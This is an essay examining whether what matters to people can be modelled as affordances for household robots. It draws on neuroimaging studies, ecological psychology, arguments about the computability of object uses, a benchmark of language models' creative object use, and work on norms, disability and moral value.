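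*Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* used a more concrete measure, asking people to draw the path they would take through each of a varied set of scenes. People tended to draw similar paths, so the pictures must contain information about where to go. But the deep neural networks' features correlated only weakly with those paths or with which parts of the picture were floor, and much more strongly with the objects in the scene.

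In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen explains the gap by saying that people connect what they see to their experience in a physical world, while AI models "only exist in a computer". None of these comparisons tested that explanation. The networks improved without bodies when the researchers changed the training labels or added language, which suggests that at least part of the gap came from what they were trained to do. The models compared with people included GPT-4, released in 2023, so the gap may not apply to the multimodal models available at the end of 2026. Robot builders still shouldn't assume that a network trained to name things will also group them by what people can do with them.

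### Situations as sums of actions

A situation, such as waiting in an elevator or visiting an elderly relative, includes expectations about how to behave as well as a place. Thornton and Tamir (2024), in *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, tested whether the brain builds its representations of situations out of representations of actions. People in the scanner judged how likely actions were in a given situation. For example, someone in an elevator is very likely to be waiting and not at all likely to be bathing.

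The researchers first measured the pattern of brain activity $\mathbf{x}_a$ that went with each action $a$. They then added the patterns together, weighting each by how likely people thought the action was in a given situation $s$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_s = \sum_a w_{sa}\,\mathbf{x}_a$$

For the visit to the relative, "talking" gets a large weight and "skiing" a small one. If situations are built from actions, the weighted sum of action patterns should resemble the measured pattern for that situation more than it resembles the patterns for other situations. Thornton and Tamir took the action patterns and the situation patterns from separate trials to avoid comparing a trial with itself.

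In 28 people, the sums matched the right situations better than the wrong ones, but the average difference in correlation was only 0.0017. The difference was reasonably consistent from person to person (a standardised effect of 0.49, p = 0.043). About 44% of the actions contributed to the best reconstruction of each situation. Sums of actions also reconstructed the patterns for mental states such as emotions, by a similarly tiny margin. Thornton and Tamir acknowledge that the reconstructions are far from perfect and that other factors must be involved.

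The exploratory results also complicate the idea that actions are the building blocks. Sums of mental-state patterns reconstructed action patterns about as well as sums of action patterns reconstructed mental-state patterns, which looks more like a network of associations than a hierarchy built up from actions.

The weights are a bigger problem for the affordance argument, because they measure how likely an action is rather than whether it is possible. Thornton and Tamir point out that people know to dance at most weddings but not at most funerals. Mourners are as able to dance as wedding guests, but custom stops them. So the experiment is better evidence that people associate situations with expected behaviour than that they represent everything they could do.

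Eperon, Doeller and colleagues (2026), in *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, extended the idea to numbers. The entorhinal cortex, deep in the temporal lobe, helps people and other animals keep track of where they are, and some neuroscientists think it also maps relations between ideas. The team taught people a game in which each number could turn into two others. In one version, 21 could become 19 or 23, and 22 could become 23 or 24. The possible actions were +2, −2, +1 and −1, and two numbers counted as similar if they allowed the same actions.

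Among 57 people, patterns in the right entorhinal cortex were more alike for numbers that shared actions (p = 0.019). The left side showed no such effect (p = 0.69), and a whole-brain search found no region that passed the statistical threshold. The result on the right held up after checks for reaction times, eye movements and the distance between numbers in the game. Still, it is a modest effect in one small area, and subtracting two from a number is very different from a physical action such as climbing a stool.

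### What a matching pattern leaves open

Even a large and reliable correlation between brain activity and affordances would leave three questions open. The first is whether the activity tracks affordances or something that often accompanies them. For example, places where people can swim usually contain a lot of water. Researchers can rule out only the alternatives they think to measure, which is why the 2025 work used photographs with unusually rich labels.

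It is also unclear whether people use the information. In the 2018 study, some regions outside the scene areas tracked actions, but their activity had no detectable relation to how people sorted the pictures. To show that someone's judgements rely on a region, researchers would need to disturb it, for example with magnetic stimulation, and see whether the judgements change.

Finally, the scans are evidence about which actions people perceive as possible, and those perceptions can be wrong. Although the University of Amsterdam describes affordances as "a measurable property of our brains", the team measured the brain's response to places that people had judged walkable or swimmable, and nobody had to try walking or swimming there. If everyone mistook thin ice for a solid path, the scans would look much the same as if the ice were solid.

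### Feelings, kinds and keepsakes

When people sort other people's activities, actions seem to matter less than feelings. For *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022) collected three-second videos of everyday activities such as eating, driving, fighting and looking after children. In two experiments, using 152 and 65 videos, people arranged the videos by similarity without being told which criteria to use.

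The researchers compared three groups of features. Visual features included the setting. Action features included the type of activity, the body parts involved and whether the person was using an object. Social and affective features included the number of people, how social the activity was, and how pleasant and how intense it seemed. The social and affective group explained more than twice as much variation on its own as either of the others in the first experiment, and six times as much in the second. Pleasantness and intensity contributed most. EEG recordings suggest that the brain processes social and affective features last, with visual features making their own contribution from about 66 milliseconds, action features from 162 and social and affective features from 446.

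This isn't a direct test of affordances, because the action features described what the people in the videos were doing and not what the viewer could do. A defender of premise 1 could also say that pleasantness tracks benefit and harm, so people rate a fight as unpleasant because fights injure people. But that defence gives up Gibson's biological standard of benefit and harm. A robot that modelled only the physical action would group a hug with a wrestling hold, because both involve two people gripping each other with their arms.

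People seem to sort objects by several standards, and possible action is only one of them. In a 2020 paper, Martin Hebart and colleagues analyzed 1.46 million trials in which people saw three objects from a set of 1,854 and chose the odd one out. A model with 49 dimensions predicted the choices well, and a larger dataset from 2023, with 4.7 million choices, yielded 66 dimensions. Some dimensions relate to use, such as those for tools, transport and clothing, while others relate to kind (animals, plants), material (metal, wood) or appearance (round, red).

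Body size may also matter. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* presents evidence that people's knowledge of objects separates relatively small things they could handle from larger ones. The journal's editors called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete.

How people sort things also depends on why they are sorting them. An adult childproofing the kitchen will group the stool, the bucket and the open drawer together, though she might never do so in an odd-one-out task. In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. Her list for that might include the cat, a photograph album and her mother's urn, but it wouldn't include the flour jar, which she could carry out just as easily.

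## Which affordances are relevant, and whether they can be listed

An adult making tea could also crawl under a chair, throw her phone across the room or balance the mug on the step stool. She will probably do none of these, but they are all affordances, so a designer who models affordances has to choose which ones to include. According to premise 5, designers can make this choice, and the chosen affordances fit into a finite model.

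### Invitations, landscapes and fields

Gibson distinguished what a postbox affords from the attraction someone feels towards it when she has a letter to send. In 2012 the psychologist Rob Withagen and three colleagues brought that attraction into ecological psychology with the term "invitation", meaning an affordance that draws a particular agent to act at a particular moment. Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, quotes their view that the environment can urge a person to act as well as offer neutral options. Her example is a pizza, which affords eating at any time but draws someone to eat only when she is hungry or wants pizza.

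In 2014, the philosophers Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein made a related distinction between the *landscape* of affordances and the *field*. The landscape contains everything the surroundings offer to people who share a form of life, meaning a community's abilities and customary ways of doing things. The field contains only the affordances that stand out as relevant to one person in one situation. A postbox is part of the landscape in any community with a postal service, and it enters someone's field when they have a letter to post.

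A toddler lacks many of her community's abilities, so a robot needs to model a narrower set of affordances for her than the community's. Baggs and Chemero suggested one in 2019 when they distinguished a habitat, which holds the resources typical for a species, from an *umwelt*, which depends on one individual's abilities. Reaching the top shelf from the step stool is in the adult's umwelt but not in the toddler's.

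Maiese, who works in the enactive tradition, argues that some affordances stand out for a person because of affective framing, a spontaneous, bodily way of filtering information according to what matters to that person. For example, someone afraid of driving in snow sees the road as dangerous before thinking about it, and her faster heartbeat is part of seeing it that way. Without such framing, Maiese says, people would face a potentially endless array of options.

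The table applies these ideas to the step stool.

| Filter | Adult wants something from the top shelf | Toddler is nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | Stepping up, sitting, propping a door open, and everything else people in this community can do with a stool | The same |
| Umwelt | Adult: stepping up and reaching the shelf | Toddler: climbing to the counter, but not reaching the shelf |
| Invitations (the field) | The stool draws the adult to step up | The stool may also draw the toddler to climb |
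| Affective framing | The stool stands out to the adult as useful | The stool stands out to the adult as a danger if she is worried, but perhaps not if she is busy |

The landscape of affordances excludes hardly anything. Invitations narrow the options much further and help to predict what people will do next, but they leave out most harms because people aren't drawn to being harmed. A robot that modelled only invitations would expect the toddler to climb the stool but would not represent the risk that the tea at the top could scald her. Affective framing can pick out this danger, but only if the adult has noticed it, and a robot's help is most useful when the adult hasn't.

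People can be drawn to things that are bad for them. Maiese wants to use affective framing to explain how agency breaks down in mental disorder, and she distinguishes adaptive from maladaptive ways of responding to affordances. A designer also can't keep only the conventional uses of objects, because unconventional uses can be good ones. Maiese gives the example of standing on a chair to change a light bulb.

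### Where the goals come from

The affordance argument was appealing because designers wouldn't have to list human concerns. But invitations, fields and affective framing all use a person's goals, needs and concerns to determine which affordances are relevant, so defining what matters to people as the relevant affordances is circular. The landscape avoids this circularity with respect to one person's current goals, but it includes far too many affordances to be a useful selection.

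A robot could partly avoid this circularity by watching what people do. If the toddler has headed for the stool nine of the last ten times it stood by the counter, the robot can predict, without a theory of her goals, that she will do so again.

Observation works best for things people do often. The adult may not touch her mother's urn for years, so a robot that inferred relevance from behaviour would rank the urn below the kettle. The toddler's behaviour shows what she wants to do, but not what the adult wants for her. The robot probably has to ask, or be told, to learn that the adult wants the toddler off the counter and the ashes in the urn.

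Engineers can manage this problem because people can give a robot goals. If the goal is that nobody gets burned, the robot can ignore that the chair can be crawled under and attend to the fact that the stool can be climbed. But the problem counts against premise 1, because the concerns come first and determine which affordances are relevant.

### The many uses of a screwdriver

Three researchers, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger, think that the difficulty goes deeper than selection. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, point out that a screwdriver can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They call its uses "indefinite" rather than infinite, meaning that nobody can know them all beforehand. Their argument can be set out like this:

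1. What someone can use a thing for depends on her goals and on the actions available to her, as well as on the thing.
2. Goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another, so new uses keep appearing.
3. So nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance.
4. Nobody can deduce one use from another either. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that you can crack a coconut on its corner.
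5. An algorithm can find only what it can derive from the objects, properties and relations in its ontology.
6. So no algorithm can find all the uses of a thing.

They then argue that organisms do find new uses, so some of what organisms do is not computable. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible for any system that runs on algorithms, including a robot that can move and learn.

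Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The world is not a theorem* that the uses of a thing don't form a set. Two sets are equal if they have the same members. To compare the uses of a screwdriver with those of a chisel, we would need to know that some use of the screwdriver is not, and never will be, a use of the chisel. Since we can't know this, they conclude that neither set theory nor any mathematics built on it applies to affordances.

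This seems to confuse whether something belongs to a set with whether anyone can tell. The people who climbed this stool last year form a set even if nobody kept count. Kauffman and Roli would answer that future uses are different, because they don't exist yet and have no names. However, *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) shows how a model can have room for uses that nobody has named. It defines an affordance as a relation among actors, objects and environments, each with its properties. Leaving out the notation for the properties, this is

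$$\varphi \subseteq A \times O \times E$$

Two people, five objects and three situations give 30 combinations and $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) different relations. Each relation is a set of combinations in which some action is possible. It counts as an action only once someone has recognised and named it. Most of these relations would be of no interest, but they already include the useful ones.

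Kauffman and Roli accept that we can model affordances within a frame that someone has already chosen. They still argue that no choice of people, objects and properties is ever final. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that mathematics doesn't apply.

### Can an algorithm find a use that nobody gave it?

A robot could work out from an engine block's properties that the block can serve as a paperweight and crack coconuts, even though nobody can deduce the second use from the first. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program could find the coconut use if its list of the block's properties included rigid, sharp corners, and if it were also given the rule that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them and the fact that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovering a new use, because the use was already implicit in the information the program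 was given.

By that standard, people may not discover many new uses either. Someone who cracks her first coconut on an engine block presumably already knew that the block was hard and the shell brittle.

Roli and colleagues think people can also go beyond the categories they start with. They compare a program's ontology to a box of LEGO bricks, which can make a huge number of things but only by fitting together in set ways. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make new parts, so the list of parts is no longer fixed. A program could do without such a list by representing the plastic as material that can be cut anywhere. But someone has to choose that representation, and Kauffman and Roli argue that modellers choose based on what they already know is important.

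Machine learning makes this less of a restriction, since a neural network's designers don't write its categories by hand. Roli and colleagues reply that the training data and the algorithm still limit the categories implicitly, and that designers choose what the network is trained to maximise. They add that the outputs of AI systems don't come from the "historicity of internal organization". One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model's trained weights are exactly that, and that the phrase seems to mean memory. Roli and colleagues mean more than memory, because they describe bodies that constantly rebuild themselves. But they don't show that a system has to rebuild itself to find a new use for a screwdriver.

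Their reason is that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it can't tell which of the engine block's properties are worth noticing. Jaeger (2023) develops this idea in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that an organism gets its goals from the need to stay alive, while an algorithm gets them from people. Organisms also live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms live in a "small world", where someone has defined every problem.

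But a household robot doesn't need goals of its own. The adult wants to reach the shelf, and the robot only has to find something she can stand on. Roli and colleagues warn that a machine that chose its own goals would by definition not be aligned with our interests. If they are right that things can matter only to something with a living body, the robot must get its goals from people, as the filters also implied.

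The conclusion about computability is the weakest part of the argument. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that only a logical or mathematical argument can prove that something is not computable, and that no such argument about cognition is generally accepted. The standard method is to define a problem exactly and show that no program solves it. Roli and colleagues can't do this for the uses of a screwdriver, because they maintain that nobody can define the collection of those uses.

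Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts objections to language models by the limit they would establish. A task might be uncomputable, take too long to compute, be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, exceed the network's capacity, or not be a matter of computation at all. Guerzhoy doesn't discuss Kauffman's argument, but finds that a surprising number of objections turn out to be about learning. Kauffman's argument could be recast as the claim that robots can't learn enough uses from the data they can get, which is a reasonable worry that researchers can test.

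### The exchanges of 2026

Kauffman and his colleagues have kept their position while AI systems have improved. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current systems are to some extent unpredictable but not "unprestatable". We often can't tell what an unpredictable system will do, but we could in principle describe the range of things it might do. With an unprestatable system, such as the evolving biosphere, we can't describe even that range beforehand.

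*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a similar conclusion, arguing that general intelligence in machines is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that engineers would have to model. It also rejects the common objection that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Even if that objection fails and machines can't have general intelligence, a robot might still be able to model what a toddler can do with a stool.

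*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) separates two questions that Kauffman's argument conflates. The first is whether we can state in advance every distinction a model might need. The second is whether we can tell which of those distinctions will ever become relevant.

For a finite, deterministic system that we can fully specify, a program can in principle list every way of grouping the states and find which distinctions matter. Ten states, for example, can be grouped in 115,975 ways. The system must eventually repeat itself, so the program can run it until it does and record which distinctions mattered. Palessandro notes that for large systems this may take more time or memory than anyone has.

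Infinite systems are different. Palessandro's example amounts to an endless row of hidden switches and one visible light. At each step, the system either sets the light to match one of the switches or turns it off. To predict the light, we need to know only the switches that the system is going to copy. The list of possible variables is therefore complete from the start: switch 1, switch 2, and so on. Palessandro then lets a computation choose the switches, so that

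$$\text{switch } n \text{ will become relevant} \iff \text{program } n \text{ halts when given } n \text{ as its input}$$

Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide the right-hand side for every $n$. So although all the switches are on the list, no algorithm can decide for every switch whether it will ever become relevant.

This supports part of what Kauffman and his colleagues believe, because a complete description of a system doesn't guarantee that we can work out which distinctions will be needed. But it doesn't give organisms any advantage over machines unless organisms can solve the halting problem. The difficulty also comes from asking which switches will ever matter, with no time limit. Palessandro shows that the relevant switches at any step are computable, so we could find out which ones will matter in the next thousand steps. A robot deciding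 where to put the stool this afternoon faces a similarly limited question.

Something is relevant here if it helps predict the light, which Palessandro chose as the target before the analysis began. For the kitchen, someone would also have to choose what the model should predict, such as whether the toddler gets hurt.

### How well language models find unusual uses

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI systems repurpose objects. A typical case is using a key to open a sealed box, which works because the key's tip is rigid and sharp. The researchers had the language model GPT-5.2 divide 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts and list 157,427 affordances, about 41 per object.

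Each entry includes an action and its conditions. To cut something with glass, for example, you may have to break the glass first, and the material you are cutting must be softer than glass. The same object can have several entries for different states, as with a vacuum cleaner bag that can store things when empty and serve as a cushion when full.

Qian and colleagues turned these entries into about 14,000 tasks. In each task, a model was given a problem and a set of objects, with the properties of every part, and had to choose an object and the part of it to use.

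| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (highest score) | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Nano (lowest score for object and part) | 57% | 12% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 19% |

The models did better when the intended use was more common. In a preliminary test, asking a model to reason step by step about parts and properties raised the average feasibility of its solutions only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5.

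There is reason to be cautious about these scores. GPT-5.2 wrote the answer key but chose the right object and part in fewer than one task in five, which suggests that some tasks have more than one reasonable answer. Qian and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model reject tasks with a better or equally good alternative, but that model could have made mistakes. All ten models tested are also older than the strongest models at the end of 2026.

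The benchmark can't show whether a machine can find a use that nobody has listed, because it scores any answer outside its list as wrong. It shows that language models sometimes find unusual uses but often miss them, and that some models are twice as good at finding them as others. The misses seem to come more from what each model has learned than from a limit that applies to all algorithms.

### Doing without a complete list

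A finite model of affordances could be useful even if it is incomplete. A list of 41 affordances doesn't cover everything people can do with an object, and Kauffman and his colleagues are probably right that no list could, at least if it has to include uses that depend on future goals and inventions.

Roli and colleagues accept this. They compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians kept using number theory after Gödel, and engineers can likewise keep building AI for particular purposes, extending a model whenever something doesn't fit. Roli and colleagues stress that this process never ends, but a robot can be useful even with an incomplete model.

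A designer can also avoid listing uses altogether if the robot can work out what would happen when a given person does a given thing with an object. The toddler might treat the screwdriver as a drumstick, a wand or a spoon. The robot doesn't have to anticipate these games to see that the point could pierce her eye or that the metal shaft could go into a socket. There are far fewer kinds of injury than kinds of play, so a model organised around outcomes can cover many uses that nobody thought of.

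It will still miss outcomes that nobody included. Suppose the robot's model covers choking but not chemical burns. If the toddler swallowed a button battery without choking, the robot would classify her as safe, although the battery could burn through her throat within hours. Better predictions about what she can pick up and swallow wouldn't help, because someone has to add the burn to the model.

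## Customs, norms and values

Gibson recognised that a postbox affords mailing letters only where there is a postal service. Custom can also rule out an action that an object physically allows. A roped-off chair in a museum would hold a sitter's weight, but visitors may not sit on it.

The experiments with photographs tested whether people sort the world by what it affords them. Premise 1 requires that everything that matters to people, including customs, rights and attachments, can be reduced to affordances. The experiments couldn't show whether this is true, because it is a philosophical question.

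### What a thing is for

In *Canonical affordances in context*, Costall (2012) argues that Gibson caused confusion by treating manufactured and natural things alike. Costall calls the conventional use of a thing its "canonical affordance". A chair is for sitting on, even when it is empty or someone is standing on it, and no individual sitter decides this. Someone unfamiliar with postboxes can't discover what they are for by looking at one, and would normally learn this from other people rather than make up a use.

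The linguist James Pustejovsky arrived at a similar idea in the 1990s by studying words. He proposed that part of a noun's meaning is a "telic role", the purpose of the thing it names. This helps explain why people who hear that someone "began the novel" usually assume she began reading it. A telic role is easy for a robot to store, since each kind of object needs only an entry or two, such as "boiling water" for a kettle. It also identifies one use among the dozens a thing has.

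Costall warns that such an entry isn't enough, because an object's use depends on other objects and on the events that bring them together. He describes archaeology students from Copenhagen who excavated the campsite of the Roskilde rock festival. They found plenty of beer cans and used condoms, a few food wrappers and a single hash pipe. These all have obvious uses, but nothing the students dug up showed that there had been music. Similarly, a robot could identify what every cup and plate in the kitchen is for and still miss that the adult has set them out for her mother's memorial.

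### Forms of life and other people

Rietveld and Kiverstein make the community part of the definition of an affordance by referring to its form of life, a term they take from Wittgenstein. In the version that Rietveld and Rietveld give in *Affordances and Architecture*, the ability in Chemero's formula no longer has to belong to one individual:

Affords-φ(aspect of the environment, ability available in a form of life)

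This definition suits the postbox but is less convincing for an ordinary chair, which Rietveld and Rietveld say affords sitting only against a background of practices of sitting on chairs. Someone who has always sat on the floor could still lower herself onto a chair, and it would hold her. Custom explains why a carpenter made the chair and why most people would think of sitting on it, but whether someone can sit on it depends on its height and strength.

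Other people also change what someone can do. Psychologists call the opportunities for interaction that people offer one another "social affordances". Koutamanis gives the example of an occupied chair, which nobody else can sit on. But if a parent is sitting in it, the chair and the parent's lap together make a better seat for a small child. Some opportunities exist only for groups, as when two people carry a sofa that neither could lift alone.

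In 2021 the cognitive scientist Edward Baggs argued that all affordances are social. According to *Being Perceived and Being “Seen”*, the psychologist Harry Heft had argued that people's perception of affordances is social in every respect, because culture shapes how it develops and because people live in surroundings that others have altered. This seems right about most things in a kitchen. A toddler learns about spoons from adults who hand her spoons. But how she learns to perceive an affordance is separate from what makes it exist. She could fall off a stool even if nobody had ever shown her one. The claim that all affordances are social is plausible if it means that people learn about affordances from one another, but the fall is a counterexample if it means that every affordance depends on a community's practices.

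### What people can do and what they may do

Koutamanis describes a roped-off museum chair as "not sittable for visitors" and classes the rope as a cultural constraint on what the chair affords. But a visitor could step over the rope and sit down, so the chair is "not sittable" only in the sense that she isn't allowed to sit there. If "affords" is used in that sense, "affordance" becomes another word for permission, and the museum's rule alone determines whether the chair affords sitting. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016), in *Are affordances normative?*, strictly separate affordances from norms. They argue that affordances have no standards of correctness of their own, so using one can be right or wrong only by the standards of a social practice.

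The table separates possibility, conventional use and permission.

| Action | Possible? | What the thing is for? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing a letter in a working postbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mailing a letter after the postal service has closed | No | It used to be | Nobody has reason to forbid it |
| Sitting on the museum chair | Yes | It was when someone made it | No |
| Drinking from a stranger's water bottle | Yes | Yes | No |
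| Standing on a kitchen chair to change a bulb | Yes | No | Usually |
| Emptying the urn into the bin | Yes | No | No |

A robot can't work out the last column from the other two. The stranger's bottle and the postbox have the same entries for possibility and use, but only one of the actions is permitted.

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between two kinds of rules explains why the postbox and the museum chair seem to be opposites. Some rules create an activity, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible. Others regulate something people could do anyway, as table manners regulate eating. The rules of a postal service make it possible to mail a letter, while the museum's rule forbids sitting, which the chair already makes possible. So customs can help create an affordance, but they can also restrict the use of affordances that exist without them.

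The best reply to the objection comes from van Dijk and Rietveld, who argue in *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances* (2017) that neither practices nor affordances come first. They point out that a hammer is heavy *enough* to drive in a nail, and that "enough" makes sense only given the practice of hammering. That practice in turn continues because people keep using hammers to drive in nails. Similarly, a passenger who types quietly in the silent area of a train follows the rule and helps keep the area silent.

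This account explains conventional uses well, but it doesn't show that permission is a kind of possibility. Van Dijk and Rietveld write that a neighbour's bottle of water on the train offers the opportunity to drink, although drinking from it would be highly inappropriate. They therefore need two separate facts, one about what the passenger can do and one about what is appropriate, though the two may depend on each other.

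*Cultural Affordances* blurs the difference between what people can do and what norms allow. It suggests that a red traffic light affords stopping because drivers share certain expectations, but that on an empty street at 4 a.m. it might afford breaking the rule. However, the driver could also have run the light at noon. Doing so would just have been more dangerous and more likely to be seen.

A home robot needs to keep track of both what people can do and what others allow or encourage them to do. Reed used the term "field of promoted action" for the affordances that other people make available or draw to a child's attention, excluding those they forbid. A toddler's field might include a spoon and wooden blocks but not a step stool, which her parents forbid because she can climb it. If the robot deleted "climbing" from its record of the stool because of this rule, it would lose the reason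 for the rule.

### Whose body the model describes

Even a model limited to what actions are possible has to specify who can perform them. Gibson had to explain how animals can share an environment if each perceives it in relation to its own body. In *Enacting a social ecology*, McGann (2014) argues that two agents share an environment to the extent that they can perceive and act on it in similar ways, which he expects of almost all animals of the same species. That assumption is accurate enough for comparing people with fish, but two people in the same kitchen can differ greatly in what they can perceive and do there.

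In *Activist affordances* (2023), the anthropologist Arseli Dokumacı studies how disabled people get through everyday tasks, such as buttoning a shirt, peeling a potato and prostrating in prayer. She draws on filmed fieldwork in Turkey and Quebec and on her own experience. Her earlier article, *People as Affordances* (2020), focuses on people with rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease that inflames the joints. It defines disability as a shrinking of the affordances available in an environment. For example, someone with inflamed fingers may not be able to open a twist-off cap in the usual way.

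Dokumacı is most interested in what people do next. Some people she filmed bit the cap off, and others used the altered shape of their hands to squeeze and turn it. She calls such improvisations "activist affordances" because they make up for possibilities that people's surroundings fail to offer. A man she calls Ahmet leaves his shirts partly buttoned so he can take them off like pullovers. A robot that had learned about laundry from people with pain-free hands might treat those shirts as unfinished work and button them fully, removing an affordance that Ahmet had made for himself.

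Ahmet grew up in a Turkish village, where the way to school was a rough footpath that he couldn't walk. He had no wheelchair, and there was no bus. His father carried him to school and back in his arms almost until middle school, and again when Ahmet returned after a five-year break. Dokumacı describes this as one person becoming an affordance for another. If we compared the path only with Ahmet's body, we would conclude that he couldn't get to school. We would need to include his father's strength, devotion and belief in education, since a strong man who didn't care would have left him at home.

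Averaging across people makes these errors worse. Suppose one adult in a household can reach 210 cm standing, and another can reach 130 cm from a wheelchair. A robot that relied on their average reach of 170 cm might put the cups on a shelf at 165 cm, where the second adult can't reach them. A separate model for each person would solve this, but it would have to include more than success and failure. If Ahmet can fasten a button only in severe pain, a curve showing his chance of success would look the same as if he could fasten it easily.

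Dokumacı's fieldwork covers chronic pain and limited mobility, and it doesn't measure how common each improvisation is. She told Nate Tilton in an interview that readers had asked how her idea applies to other disabilities, especially mental ones. But even without knowing how common Ahmet's method is, a designer can see that a robot working for Ahmet has to learn it from him.

### Good and ill

Gibson meant the term "affordances" to describe more than possibilities. In a 1966 passage that Costall quotes, Gibson says he coined the word "as a substitute for values", because "values" was burdened with old philosophical meanings.

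The substitution works well when only one person is involved and the harm is to her body. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to understand that tea that can scald the toddler is bad for her. The substitution works less well when people's interests conflict. Suppose the toddler and her visiting cousin both want the last glass of milk, which would nourish them equally. The cousin went without yesterday, so many people would say it is his turn. That is a reason to give him the milk, but it isn't a difference in what the milk affords the two children.

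In 2008 the psychologist Eranda Jayawickreme and Chemero proposed "ecological moral realism", which combines Gibson's realism about affordances with virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. On this view, a situation can really offer an opportunity to act well, and a person's virtues help her to perceive and take it. When the toddler cries, a kind adult notices a chance to comfort her that a callous one misses. An advantage of the theory is that it allows people to be wrong about moral opportunities, just as they can be wrong about stairs.

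A crying toddler offers an opportunity for cruelty as well as kindness, and a cruel person may be very good at noticing the opportunity for cruelty. Describing the situation only as a match between opportunities and abilities doesn't distinguish the two. Virtue ethicists can explain the difference, for example by arguing that kindness is part of a good human life, but that explanation relies on an account of a good life, which a list of affordances doesn't provide.

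The philosopher Michael Klenk used affordances in 2021 to explain how manufactured things can have moral value. He was responding to the view that a thing embodies the values its designers intended it to serve, as a sea dyke embodies safety. Klenk objected that we often can't tell what the designers intended, and that people find new uses for things. On his account, a thing embodies a value if it meets two conditions:

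1. It gives certain people, in certain conditions, the ability to do something.
2. There is reason to welcome or oppose their having that ability.

On Klenk's account, an assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy, whatever its designers had in mind. A spoon can also be used to kill, so he distinguishes the two by asking how many people would gain the ability to kill, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are.

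This is useful to engineers because they can investigate much of the first condition by watching people use things. But the second condition is about reasons, and Klenk leaves open which things are valuable. He also sees little hope of defining "normal" circumstances without value judgements. A robot could estimate how often adults use a step stool to reach the shelf and how often toddlers climb it and fall. Someone would still have to decide how much risk the convenience is worth, which is the kind of judgement Premise 1 was supposed to make unnecessary.

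### Ashes, a promise, pain and a view

Some things matter to people without seeming to offer them any action. A defender of premise 1 can try to redescribe these as affordances too, by saying that the urn affords remembering, mourning and taking comfort.

To test this, suppose the robot knocks over the urn, vacuums up the ashes and refills the urn with ash from the wood stove. The adult never finds out. The urn still gives her somewhere to remember her mother and comforts her as much as before. But she has lost something she cared about, because she wanted to keep her mother's ashes, not just believe she had kept them.

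The defender can answer that the urn used to afford being near her mother's remains and no longer does. That is true, but it brings the mother, her death and the history of the ashes into the description of the affordance. The robot would have to represent whose ashes they are before it could recognise the affordance. *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition* tries to extend affordances to absent things, starting from the observation that every affordance involves an action that hasn't happened yet. This may help to explain how an architect deals with a building that hasn't been built, but it helps less with the urn, which matters because of a person who has died.

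The five premises support the conclusion only if "affords" has the same meaning in all of them. If the word covers mourning, owing and being glad that something exists, premise 1 is true almost by definition, because anything that matters to people affords at least caring about it. But the evidence that observers can detect affordances comes from stairs, doorways and slopes, and it doesn't show that a robot could detect affordances in this wider sense. If "affords" keeps the narrower sense that fits the evidence, premise 1 is false.

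A promise is even harder to describe in terms of affordances. Suppose the adult promised her mother that she would scatter the ashes at sea. The promise changed what she ought to do with them, but she can still either scatter or keep them. It also gave her mother social affordances, such as relying on the promise or releasing her daughter from it. Those ended when her mother died, yet many people would say that the promise still binds the daughter. If the robot recorded only what people can do with the urn, it would have no reason to remind her of the promise.

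Another person's pain is easier to describe in terms of affordances, because it usually gives people something to do. *Being a team player* quotes a definition of social affordances that uses the example of a friend's sad face, which invites comfort. A robot that recognised when someone needed comfort or a painkiller could do a lot of good. But if a toddler has a toothache at night and nothing will ease it until the dentist opens, an adult can do much less about her pain, though it is just as bad for her. The pain matters because of how it feels to her, and that is also why the opportunity to help matters.

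People can fail to recognise someone else's pain. When six-year-old Ahmet asked his father to carry him, his father at first thought he was playing around. Some theorists hold that we can perceive other people's mental states directly, but Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, find that nobody has yet developed a coherent research programme from this idea, and recommend building one on Gibson's account of information. If such a programme succeeded, it might help a robot notice a toothache, but the robot's designers would still have to make preventing pain one of its goals.

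Describing a distant landscape by its affordances leaves out less of what matters to people. The hills outside the kitchen window afford looking at, and they afford climbing to a fit adult with a free afternoon. If looking counts as an action, this covers much of what people enjoy about a view, but not their concern for places they will never see. In 1967 the economist John Krutilla observed that some people value the existence of wilderness even though they would hate to be in it. Economists now call this "existence value". The adult might oppose a quarry on the far side of the hills even if it changed nothing she could see or do.

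## How robots learn affordances

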